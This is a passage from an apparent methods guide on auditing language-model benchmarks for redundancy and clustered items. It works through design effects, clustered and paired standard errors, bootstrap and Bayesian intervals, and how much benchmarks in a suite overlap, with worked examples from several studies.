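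S(i, j) = exp(−(τ/2) × [D(pᵢ‖pⱼ) + D(pⱼ‖pᵢ)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, which makes S equal to 1. The constant τ adjusts the scale to the typical divergence in the benchmark. Anyone who has already run the benchmark can compute S without running the model again, provided they saved the full probabilities. Developers of closed models usually don't provide these.

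To test the measure, Uzunoğlu and colleagues built RedundantQA, which has 255 sets of five multiple-choice questions on biology, economics, history and popular culture. Each set has a reference question, two paraphrases of it, and two distractor questions with similar wording but a different meaning. For example, the reference question "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?" has the paraphrase "Which process produces ATP from sugar molecules?" and the distractor "What process stores glucose in cells?" A good measure should match the reference question with its paraphrases but not with the distractors.

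| Measure | Paraphrases matched | Distractors matched |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive similarity | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Text embeddings (MiniLM) | 54.1% | 21.1% |
| Correlation across all models | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| Correlation across Llama models only | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Overlap of word pairs | 4.5% | 53.7% |

The two correlation rows use the probability that each model gives to the right answer, which carries more information than whether the model answered correctly. These correlations rarely match distractors, but they miss at least half of the paraphrases. They miss far more when all the models come from one family, probably because the probabilities vary too little across similar models. Every measure caught all the exact copies except word-pair overlap, which caught 96.3%.

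The test favors predictive similarity more than a real benchmark would. By design, the paraphrases have the same answer as the reference question and the distractors have a different one. A measure built from the model's predictions of the answer could therefore do well by detecting shared answers, even if it doesn't capture what the questions are about. RedundantQA has no set of unrelated questions with the same answer, which would show whether the measure detects similar questions or only shared answers.

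This would matter most on yes-or-no benchmarks, where unrelated questions often share an answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared the similarities that different models in the same family assign to the same pairs of questions. The average correlation between models was 0.75 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.34 on BoolQ and 0.25 on StrategyQA, the two yes-or-no benchmarks. On such benchmarks, the measure may partly reflect which answer a model leans towards, though the lower correlations don't prove it.

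### HARMONY and the pruning experiment

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use predictive similarity to sort a benchmark's items into between 2 and 20 groups, and then ask whether a model's overall accuracy is typical of its accuracy in each group. Their score for this is called HARMONY. Let wᵢ be group i's share of the items, aᵢ the model's accuracy on it, and μ the overall accuracy. Each group gets a mass

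pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ, with Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²),

so a group counts for more if it is large and if its accuracy is close to the overall figure. With k groups,

HARMONY = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k.

The score is 1 when all groups have equal mass and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all of it. The value of b, which determines what counts as far from μ, is about 1.5 times the median distance of the groups' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

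This choice of b can give a less even model the higher HARMONY score. In the invented suite from the first section, model X scores 80%, 60% and 20% on skills A, B and C, and model Y scores 70%, 70% and 60%. Y is clearly more even, but by my calculation X's HARMONY is 0.52 and Y's is 0.48. For X, b is about 30 points, so only skill C counts as far from the mean. For Y, b falls to the minimum of 2 points, so skill C again counts as far away, although it is only 9 points below the mean. A model with the same accuracy on every skill would score 0.73, not 1, because the groups are unequal in size.

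The example with three groups is extreme, but the problem is general. As long as b is above its minimum, doubling every gap between groups also doubles b and leaves HARMONY unchanged. The score depends on unequal group sizes and on groups that stand out from the rest, but not on the size of the gaps in percentage points. An auditor should therefore report each group's accuracy alongside the score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend using HARMONY to supplement such a breakdown, not replace it.

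The groups can be very small. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that on the special relativity questions in MMLU's college physics set, Qwen3-4B scores 71.4% and the larger Qwen3-14B scores 57.1%, although Qwen3-4B is well behind overall. Five and four right answers out of seven would give these percentages, so the difference may be a single question.

HARMONY doesn't depend much on predictive similarity. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped items by ordinary text embeddings instead, the new scores correlated at 0.90 with the old ones. The score can therefore be used for closed models.

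In the pruning experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed items with very high predictive similarity to others and recomputed each model's accuracy. Benchmarks with low HARMONY lost more of their items, up to half. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions.

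The low-HARMONY benchmarks lost more items than the others, but this doesn't seem to be why they changed more. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed an equal share of items from every benchmark, at shares from 10% to 50%. Removing more than about 30% made little further difference.

I find this convincing evidence that repeated items in some benchmarks are easier or harder than the rest, so repetition shifts the score. The link with HARMONY is partly arithmetic, because removing items from the large groups can't move a model's average much if its accuracy is the same in every group. Like the reweighting of the video benchmarks, the experiment examines the models' scores, not their ranking. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe pruning as a diagnostic and don't recommend it for building benchmarks.

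### Why the random-subset curve measures surplus

The most widely quoted kind of redundancy result comes from a different procedure, which compares model rankings on random subsets of a benchmark's items with the ranking on the full benchmark. For each share of the items, Zhang and colleagues averaged the correlation with the full ranking over 100 random draws. They counted the remaining items as redundant once this average reached 0.95, and concluded that at least half of the items were redundant in most of their 18 benchmarks.

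The 50 strongest models needed more items than the 50 weakest. On RealWorldQA, a test with everyday photographs, they needed nearly 80% of the items. Zhang and colleagues concluded that items are less redundant for stronger models.

The curve doesn't require any two items to be alike, as a simple case shows. This calculation is also my own. Take 1,000 entirely distinct items that the average model has a 50% chance of passing, with no link between the items beyond each model's true score. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation σ, the expected correlation between scores on m random items and scores on all n is

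r = √((σ² + 0.25/n) / (σ² + 0.25/m)).

The 0.25 is the variance of a single item with a 50% pass rate. The table gives the results for two groups of models.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Correlation using half of the items | Items needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.99 | about 180 |
| 3 points | 0.91 | about 670 |

(Rank correlations would be slightly lower.)

The 1,000 items include no duplicates, but by the 0.95 rule they are 82% redundant for the widely spread models and 33% redundant for the closely matched ones. The closer the models are, the more items it takes to rank them.

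This could explain the difference between strong and weak models without any difference in the items. The 50 strongest models on a leaderboard may well have closer scores than the 50 weakest, which can range from mediocre to barely working. Zhang and colleagues list the dependence on the choice of models as a limitation. Comparing the strong models with weaker ones whose scores are equally close together would test this explanation directly.

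The correlations in the curve are also inflated because the full benchmark includes the sample. If every model had the same true score and the ranking were pure luck, scores on half of the items would still have a correlation of 0.71 with scores on the whole benchmark. Correlating scores on one half of the items with scores on the other half avoids this.

Real duplicates affect the curve, but an auditor can't identify them from the curve alone. Suppose a benchmark's 1,000 items are 100 questions that each appear ten times. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the half-sample correlation is 0.97, compared with 0.91 for 1,000 distinct items. It is higher because a lucky guess is repeated across a question's copies, which raises the score on both the half-sample and the full benchmark. But 1,000 distinct items would also give 0.97 if the standard deviation of the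 true scores were 5.6 points. The residual correlations would immediately distinguish these two benchmarks.

Choosing items carefully instead of at random can reveal more redundancy. *Metabench* uses the results of more than 5,000 models to find the most informative items in six benchmarks, and keeps less than 3% of the 28,632 total. In Ramprasath's study, 5% of the items in a 565-item version of MMLU gave a rank correlation of 0.78 with the full ranking when chosen at random, and 0.96 when chosen by item response theory. The 0.96 is probably optimistic, because the study chose the items using results from the same models it then ranked. On BBQ, a test of social bias, even 20% of the items, chosen by item response theory, gave a correlation of only 0.63.

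## Work out how much independent evidence the items give

A hundred items that share ten templates give less evidence about a model than a hundred unrelated items. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score. Unlike the Vendi score, it depends on how models' results vary. To estimate it, the auditor must group related items into clusters, either by known source, such as a template, passage or code repository, or by the results of the search for near-duplicates.

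### The design effect

Take n items in clusters of m. Every result has the same variance σ². Two results from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, and results from different clusters have none. The variance of a model's average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². The items contribute n variances of σ². Each item also has m − 1 neighbours in its cluster, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Therefore

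Var(score) = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/n is the variance for n independent items. Survey statisticians call the other factor the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation of one model's results, which is the share of their variance that lies between clusters. The effective sample size equals the number of items when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of clusters when ρ is 1, because all items in a cluster then have the same result.

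*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 items from ten templates are worth about 13 independent items. Adding more variants barely helps, because the effective sample size of k templates approaches k/ρ as the number of variants per template grows. Ten templates can therefore never be worth more than 10/0.74, or about 13.5, independent items.

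Real clusters usually differ in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average cluster size for m as a reasonable approximation. The approximation is poor when one cluster dominates, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the cluster size. The derivation above gives Σm²/n as the right replacement for m. If 91 of 100 items share a passage and the other nine stand alone, the average cluster size is 10, but Σm²/n is 82.9. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 9.2, but using the average cluster size would give 1.9.

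### Miller's clustered standard error

An auditor can also skip ρ and calculate the standard error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ],

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the result on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the model's average. Each product in the sum compares two items from the same cluster. It is positive if the model did better than its average on both or worse on both, so clusters with similar results raise the standard error.

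Miller's formula doesn't require clusters to have equal sizes or the same ρ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it with a mixed model, a regression that uses a single between-cluster variance. If questions are highly redundant in some passages but not in others, the mixed model is only approximate, while Miller's formula still estimates the right quantity.

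Miller calculated both standard errors for three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. The last column below follows from the ratio of the two.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Effective items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
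| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension. DROP has nearly three times as many items but gives a much less precise score, partly because it asks about 16 questions per passage, compared with about three in RACE-H.

A clustered standard error treats the clusters as a sample from a larger population. This makes sense for templates, since the particular templates used don't matter, but less clearly for subjects. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) studied a composite of several benchmarks, including MMLU. MMLU's share of the composite score's variance was 9.0% when the paper resampled individual items and 86.7% when it resampled whole MMLU subjects. The 86.7% figure is relevant only if the claim extends to subjects that MMLU doesn't include.

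The effective sample size also depends on the statistic, so a benchmark doesn't have just one. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

### Two models on the same items

The ρ of one model's results is the wrong one for comparing two models. If two models answer the same items, the auditor should subtract their results item by item, D = s_A − s_B, and analyse the differences. The variance of a difference is

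Var(D) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B),

so pairing removes whatever the models have in common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it gives more statistical power at no extra cost.

Pairing changes the clustering as well. A template that is equally hard for both models has no effect on D. A template that one model has mastered and the other hasn't produces the same large difference in every variant. The design effect for a comparison therefore needs the intraclass correlation of D, which can be close to zero even when each model's own ρ is 0.74. Miller's formula for the standard error of the gap is

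SE_gap = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (D_ic − D̄) )² ].

Suppose one model leads another by five points on 100 items from ten templates, and the item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of 25 points. The table shows how the evidence for the lead depends on the ρ of the differences.

| ρ of the differences | Design effect | Effective items | SE of the gap | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
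| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 3.4 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| 0.74 | 7.66 | 13 | 6.9 points | −8.6 to 18.6 |

The lead is barely statistically significant if the differences are independent, but with a ρ of 0.74, the data are compatible with the other model being eight points better. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points again would take 766 items at ten per template, or about 77 templates instead of ten.

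In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 questions from 118 expert rules for diagnosing faults in industrial equipment. The top two models score less than a point apart. A paired test that treats every question as independent gives p = 0.15, which is weak evidence that the leading model is better. When the paired test instead uses the average difference for each rule, p rises to 0.51, which is almost no evidence.

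Their figures also show that differences between models can be less clustered than the models' individual scores. Using rules as the unit makes the interval for a single model's score about 3.2 times as wide, a design effect of about 10. The standard error of the gap between the top two models becomes about 2.3 times as large, a design effect of about 5.

De Silva and colleagues report an effective sample size of about 130, which looks too low. It rests on an intraclass correlation of 0.896, which would make the intervals more than six times as wide, not 3.2 times. A widening of 3.2 times implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.2 and roughly 500 effective questions. The 0.896 may be the reliability of a model's average over 44 questions on a rule, which is always higher than the correlation between two single questions. Comparing the design effect with the ratio of clustered to ordinary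 variance can quickly reveal such a mismatch.

A design effect calculated for a single model can correct a comparison between models in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people, found that 2,400 answers were only as informative as 407 independent ones for estimating an overall rate, because answers to the same prompt were alike. But every model had answered the same prompts, which made comparisons between models more precise, so the study compared answers within each prompt instead of widening the intervals.

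Even a tiny correlation within clusters can produce a substantial design effect when the clusters are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models with adjacent ranks among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as clusters. The median ρ of the differences was 0.001, but with an average of 859 items per subject, this gave a design effect of 1.9. For the models in fourth and fifth place, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap.

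Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has too few items for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved when all items were treated as independent, and six were after the correction for subjects. An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant by the usual standard. By Kotawala's figures, the 6.6-point gap between fourth and fifth place is significant even after the correction, at about 2.6 standard errors from zero. The 1.9-point gap between fifth and sixth falls to about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant.

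### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

Qiu tested whether the design effect predicts how much scores vary. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each of 250 GSM-Symbolic templates, with 64 attempts per problem. Qiu then simulated many small evaluations. Each had 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem, but the number of templates differed.

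| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

Coverage is the share of simulated evaluations in which the interval contains the true score, which here is the model's score on the whole pool. The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula doesn't include the number of templates. With ten templates, they missed the true score about half the time.

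Qiu concludes that differences of ten points or more between candidate models can be noise on a ten-template subset. This is right if each candidate gets its own templates. If all candidates answer the same items, the noise depends on the ρ of the differences between their scores. The experiment tested only one model, so it could not measure that ρ.

The ρ of 0.74 also depends on averaging 16 attempts per problem. Averaging removes much of the luck in each problem's score, so the remaining variation is mostly real differences in difficulty, and templates explain most of those. An evaluation with one attempt per problem would have a lower ρ.

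### The finite-pool correction

Going from 100 templates to ten raised the variance by a factor of about 12. This is more than the design effect of 7.66 because the textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, and the 100-template evaluations used up much of the pool. When an evaluation includes most of the pool, its result depends little on which templates were drawn, and when it includes every template, that source of variance disappears.

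For a single difficulty level, the corrected formula is

Var(score) = (1 − t/T) × B/t + [(1 − v/N) × W + E] / (tv).

The evaluation takes t of the T templates in the pool and v of the N variants of each. B is the variance between templates, W is the variance between variants of a template, and E is the noise from a limited number of attempts. The bracketed factors containing t/T and v/N are the corrections. At one difficulty level, Qiu's 100-template evaluations took 30 of the 40 available templates, so the correction cut the first term to a quarter of its uncorrected value.

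Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot of 15 original questions and the templates made from them, then tested the formula on the other 85 questions. The textbook formula predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times that with 100, and the corrected formula predicted 3.49 times. The measured ratio was 3.52. These figures are medians over 20 splits of the questions, and errors on single splits ranged from −13% to +16%.

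The uncorrected factor is still correct for widening an ordinary interval, because the ordinary standard error is also calculated as if the supply were unlimited. With ten templates, that standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the true value of 9.2. Qiu found that intervals widened this way covered the true score at least 93% of the time.

### A much weaker effect on SWE-bench Verified

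SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories. Qiu analysed 129 sets of results that developers had submitted publicly. The median share of variance between repositories was 0.034, so two tasks from the same repository are far from duplicates. Much of this small effect reflects task difficulty, because the median fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for how hard each task was.

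Drawing tasks from only a few repositories still makes scores less precise. Forty random tasks gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave 9.0. The median submission's standard deviation was 1.25 times as large with the concentrated tasks, so those 40 tasks gave about as much information as 40/1.25² ≈ 26 random ones. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly lower standard deviation than 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories have five or more tasks, so taking eight of them comes close to covering all the repositories evenly.

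Choosing repositories with equal probability gives small ones too much weight. This lowered the average score by three to four points compared with all 500 tasks, a bias the standard deviation doesn't measure.

Planning such a test takes little work because earlier results are public. Qiu used ten random submissions to predict the spread for the other 119, and the median error was 3% or less for designs with at least two repositories. Predictions from three submissions were nearly as accurate. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of submissions, so the prediction is for a typical system and could be far off for an unusual one.

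### Where the correction fails or misleads

The correction failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened 95% intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests two causes. Pass@16 reduces 16 attempts to one yes-or-no result, so a pilot can't separate luck from real differences between variants, and its estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61. The simple design effect may also omit features of the sampling that matter more for this measure. Qiu advises labeling such intervals as uncalibrated.

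The first version of this test gave results that were too good because most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the test data at another difficulty. GSM-Symbolic has several difficulty versions of each original question, and Qiu had split the templates separately within each version. Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split avoids this problem when estimating ρ on a benchmark of modified questions.

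MATH-500, a set of competition problems, shows a different risk, which is that scores can vary with the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. It doesn't label problems that share a source, so Qiu grouped them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level and treated each combination as a cluster. Scores from evaluations that drew 12 of these groups at random had 2.87 times the standard deviation of scores from evaluations with a fixed mix. The ratio predicted from the design effect was 3.14, and widening the confidence intervals raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

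The scores varied because some evaluations happened to get easier groups of problems than others, so the variation doesn't prove that MATH-500 has clusters of related problems. With the mix of subjects and levels fixed, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. The formula fits any grouping that explains some of the variance, whether or not the items share a source. An auditor should fix the mix of subjects and difficulty first, then estimate ρ for the templates or passages that still vary.

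Kotawala's results on MMLU-Pro depend on the grouping in the same way. Random groups left four of the nine pairs unresolved, the same number as treating the items as independent. Splitting each subject in half left five unresolved, using whole subjects as groups left six, and sorting the items by difficulty into four groups left all nine unresolved.

### Too few clusters to resample

The most common alternative to a formula is the cluster bootstrap. A program draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many clusters as the original test, then recalculates the score. After thousands of repeats, it reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. This works well with many clusters but poorly with few. On SWE-bench, where the clusters are repositories, Qiu found that the range contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53%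 with two and 0% with one.

The last two figures follow from how few different draws are possible. With one repository, every draw is the same, so the interval has no width and almost never includes the true score. With two repositories, A and B, a draw can only be AA, AB or BB, so the 95% interval runs from the lower repository's score to the higher one's. It includes the true score only if one repository's score is above it and the other's is below, which happens about half the time.

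Miller's formula has the same weakness. With a single cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero. With a handful of clusters, it is usually too small. Using Student's t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, helps somewhat. With ten clusters, a 95% confidence interval then extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average instead of the usual 1.96. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) clustered its 6,684 test scenarios by their 115 templates and made a t adjustment for the parts of the test with fewer templates.

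If a test includes only one repository, an auditor cannot estimate how much repositories differ from the test alone, whatever adjustment they use. They need information from outside the test. Qiu used earlier submissions, which restored coverage to 94–95% on SWE-bench even with one repository.

### The Bayesian alternative

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to ordinary standard errors for small benchmarks in general. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies treating an average of many results as normally distributed, but the approximation is poor with few items. If a model gets all 20 items right, its ordinary standard error is zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. In their simulations with 100 independent items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

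For clustered items, they propose a statistical model with three levels. An AI model has an overall accuracy θ, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its accuracy on cluster t is θ_t, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ) and mean θ. Each answer in the cluster is right with probability θ_t. The larger d is, the less accuracy varies between clusters, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1).

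To get an interval, a program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their starting distributions and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of right answers in every cluster. It then resamples the values of θ according to these weights and reports the middle 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also prefers this kind of beta-binomial model, and describes the shortcut of putting an effective sample size into the ordinary binomial formula as a first approximation.

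In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 3 to 100 items, only the clustered Bayesian method had the right coverage, while intervals from Miller's formula were too narrow. The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the data came from the same distributions that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. The method still did well when they tried other distributions for θ.

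Those checks varied θ but not the starting distribution for d, which deserves more attention. That distribution has an average of 1, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.5 and suits templates. For SWE-bench repositories, ρ is 0.034, so d is about 28, and the starting distribution gives values that high a probability of less than one in a trillion. With only a few repositories, the data could not outweigh such a strong assumption, and the interval would be far too wide. It would be better to base the distribution on earlier models' results, which would combine this method with Qiu's.

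Bowyer and colleagues also have a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same items. It treats the items as independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of judging a five-point gap between models when the items come from ten templates.

### What evaluation software offers

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, can calculate clustered standard errors. According to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*, stderr() gives the ordinary standard error unless the user names a cluster label, as in stderr(cluster="category"). With a label, ci() calculates a confidence interval using the t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, or by resampling whole clusters if the user chooses that option. For right-or-wrong items, ci_wilson() calculates an effective sample size from the clustered standard error.

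Many evaluations will probably never use these options. The AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends accuracy() and plain stderr() as the minimum for right-or-wrong items. The documented built-in metrics also describe one model at a time. To compare two models, the documentation suggests checking whether their intervals overlap, which is a much weaker test than analysing their paired differences. An auditor who wants Miller's paired, clustered standard error has to calculate it from the item-level results.

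The software can't check whether the label is sensible. An example in the documentation clusters GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by category, and elsewhere the documentation gives physics and chemistry as examples of categories. Clustering by subject would have both the MATH-500 problem and too few clusters.

A script can also use the wrong label without raising an error. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how much AI judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, reports that clustering by source changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that for two of its four tasks, a script failed to read the field that recorded each item's source, so the intervals labelled as clustered by source were actually clustered by item. Printing the number of clusters next to the number of items, as Miller recommends, makes this kind of error easy to spot.

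## Measure the overlap between the benchmarks in a suite

The score matrix for a suite has one column per benchmark instead of one per item. If two benchmarks rank the models almost identically, a plain average counts that ranking twice. An auditor can measure this overlap by correlating pairs of benchmarks, by predicting each benchmark's scores from the others, or by estimating how many independent columns the matrix effectively has. All three results depend heavily on which models are in the matrix.

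### Correlate the benchmarks in pairs

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties,

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's ranks on the two benchmarks.

*BenchScope* applied it to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. The leaderboard averages scores on six benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH (competition mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). The correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro comes from 4,576 models on this leaderboard. In seven subsets of the models, such as one model family or only the large models, it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97.

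This is strong evidence of overlap, but the two benchmarks still rank models differently. At a correlation of 0.96, the formula above gives a root-mean-square difference of about 370 places out of 4,576 between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. *BenchScope* suggests treating pairs that correlate above 0.9 as candidates for removal, and adding a new benchmark only if it correlates below 0.7 with every existing one.

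A large suite has too many pairs of benchmarks to inspect one by one. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 54 benchmarks, which form 1,431 pairs. They ran all 54 as tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. To choose a subset, they started with the benchmark that had the lowest average correlation with the rest, then repeatedly added the one whose highest correlation with any benchmark already chosen was lowest. Once they had chosen 12, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of those 12. They concluded that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent signal.

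The figure of 12 is very uncertain, because the matrix has only 16 rows. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Even with 16 independent rows, a measured correlation of 0.7 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The rows also aren't independent, since the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness.

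With eight independent models, a benchmark of purely random scores has about a 5% chance of having a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with any given benchmark, and nearly a 50% chance of having one with at least one of 12 unrelated benchmarks. The procedure can therefore classify a benchmark as redundant by chance. It can also select a benchmark because its scores are noisy. CodePDE, which it selected first, has only five tasks, so its low correlations may not reflect a distinct skill.

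Shi and colleagues also ignored the sign of the correlations, so a benchmark that ranked models in reverse order would count as redundant. *BenchScope* treats strong negative correlations as a reason to keep a benchmark. That makes more sense for an audit, because removing such a benchmark could greatly change the average ranking.

### Predict one benchmark from the others

A benchmark can lack a close match and still be predictable from several others together. To test this, an auditor hides some models' scores on the benchmark, predicts them from the other columns, and calculates

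R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²,

where sᵢ is a hidden score, ŝᵢ is the prediction and s̄ is the average of the hidden scores. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that average.

The simplest way to measure a benchmark's overlap with the rest of a suite is to correlate its scores with those of the one other benchmark that best predicts them. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they looked for the best single predictor among the benchmarks that shared at least five models with it. The median correlation between a benchmark and its best predictor was 0.97, and the correlation was at least 0.85 for 127 of the 132 benchmarks that had an eligible predictor.

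These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from the best of many possible predictors. If a benchmark's scores were random and it had five models in common with each of 40 other benchmarks, any one of the 40 would have a 6.8% chance of correlating with it at 0.85 or more, in either direction. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 94%. Many real pairs have more than five models in common, but searching for the highest correlation favours pairs with few.

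Predicting hidden scores is a better test of overlap. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with their method, BenchPress. It estimates each score from the model's average level, the benchmark's average level and a correction based on two further numbers for each model and each benchmark. Its median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing the benchmark's average. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's median error was 4.4 points.

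BenchPress could reconstruct the whole matrix of scores from five benchmarks with a median error of 3.9 points. That figure counts each model's five known scores as predictions with zero error, and the five benchmarks were chosen using the same data. The error would probably be larger for a new set of models.

Prediction errors measured in points can be misleading when some benchmarks spread the models' scores more widely than others. Shi and colleagues applied a similar method to their matrix and listed the eight most predictable benchmarks. Three of these, BFCL, StrongReject and Reasoning Gym, had median errors of only 3 to 4 points, but they were also among the 12 benchmarks that the team had selected as independent.

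The contradiction probably arises because most models score close together on these three. A guess near the average is then only a few points off, even if the order of the models is unpredictable. R² accounts for this because it measures the error relative to the spread of the scores, so an auditor should report both R² and the error.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a predictable benchmark may still be necessary. Running it can show where a model fails, or whether the model may have seen the test data before.

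### Estimate the effective number of dimensions

The participation ratio summarises the overlap in a whole suite. If λ₁, …, λₖ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for k benchmarks, then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective number of benchmarks in a suite of k benchmarks is 1 if all of them are perfectly correlated and k if none are correlated. It works like the Vendi score, but uses models' results instead of the content of items.

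An auditor can calculate it without finding the eigenvalues. They add up to k, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. Therefore

PR = k / (1 + (k − 1)q),

where q is the average squared correlation between different benchmarks. For six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, q is 0.49 and

PR = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.49) = 6/3.45 ≈ 1.7.

Calculating the ratio from the eigenvalues gives the same result. One eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5 and the other five are 0.3 each, so the ratio is 36/20.7 ≈ 1.7.

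Such a suite does not necessarily measure about two skills. The table compares it with a suite that contains three copies of each of two benchmarks.

| Suite of six benchmarks | Participation ratio | Variance of one benchmark that the other five predict |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair correlates at 0.7 | 1.74 | 64% |
| Three copies each of two benchmarks that correlate at 0.39 | 1.74 | 100% |

In the suite of copies, an auditor could remove four benchmarks without losing any information. In the other suite, over a third of each benchmark's variance is unique to it. The ratio can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the average squared correlation. It also hardly rises as a suite grows. A hundred benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7 have a ratio of 2.02, and adding more can't raise it above 1/0.49, or about 2.04.

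*BenchScope* reports a ratio of 1.66 out of 6 for the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, close to the value in the worked example. It describes this as roughly two effective measurement axes but warns against reading the ratio as a literal count of skills.

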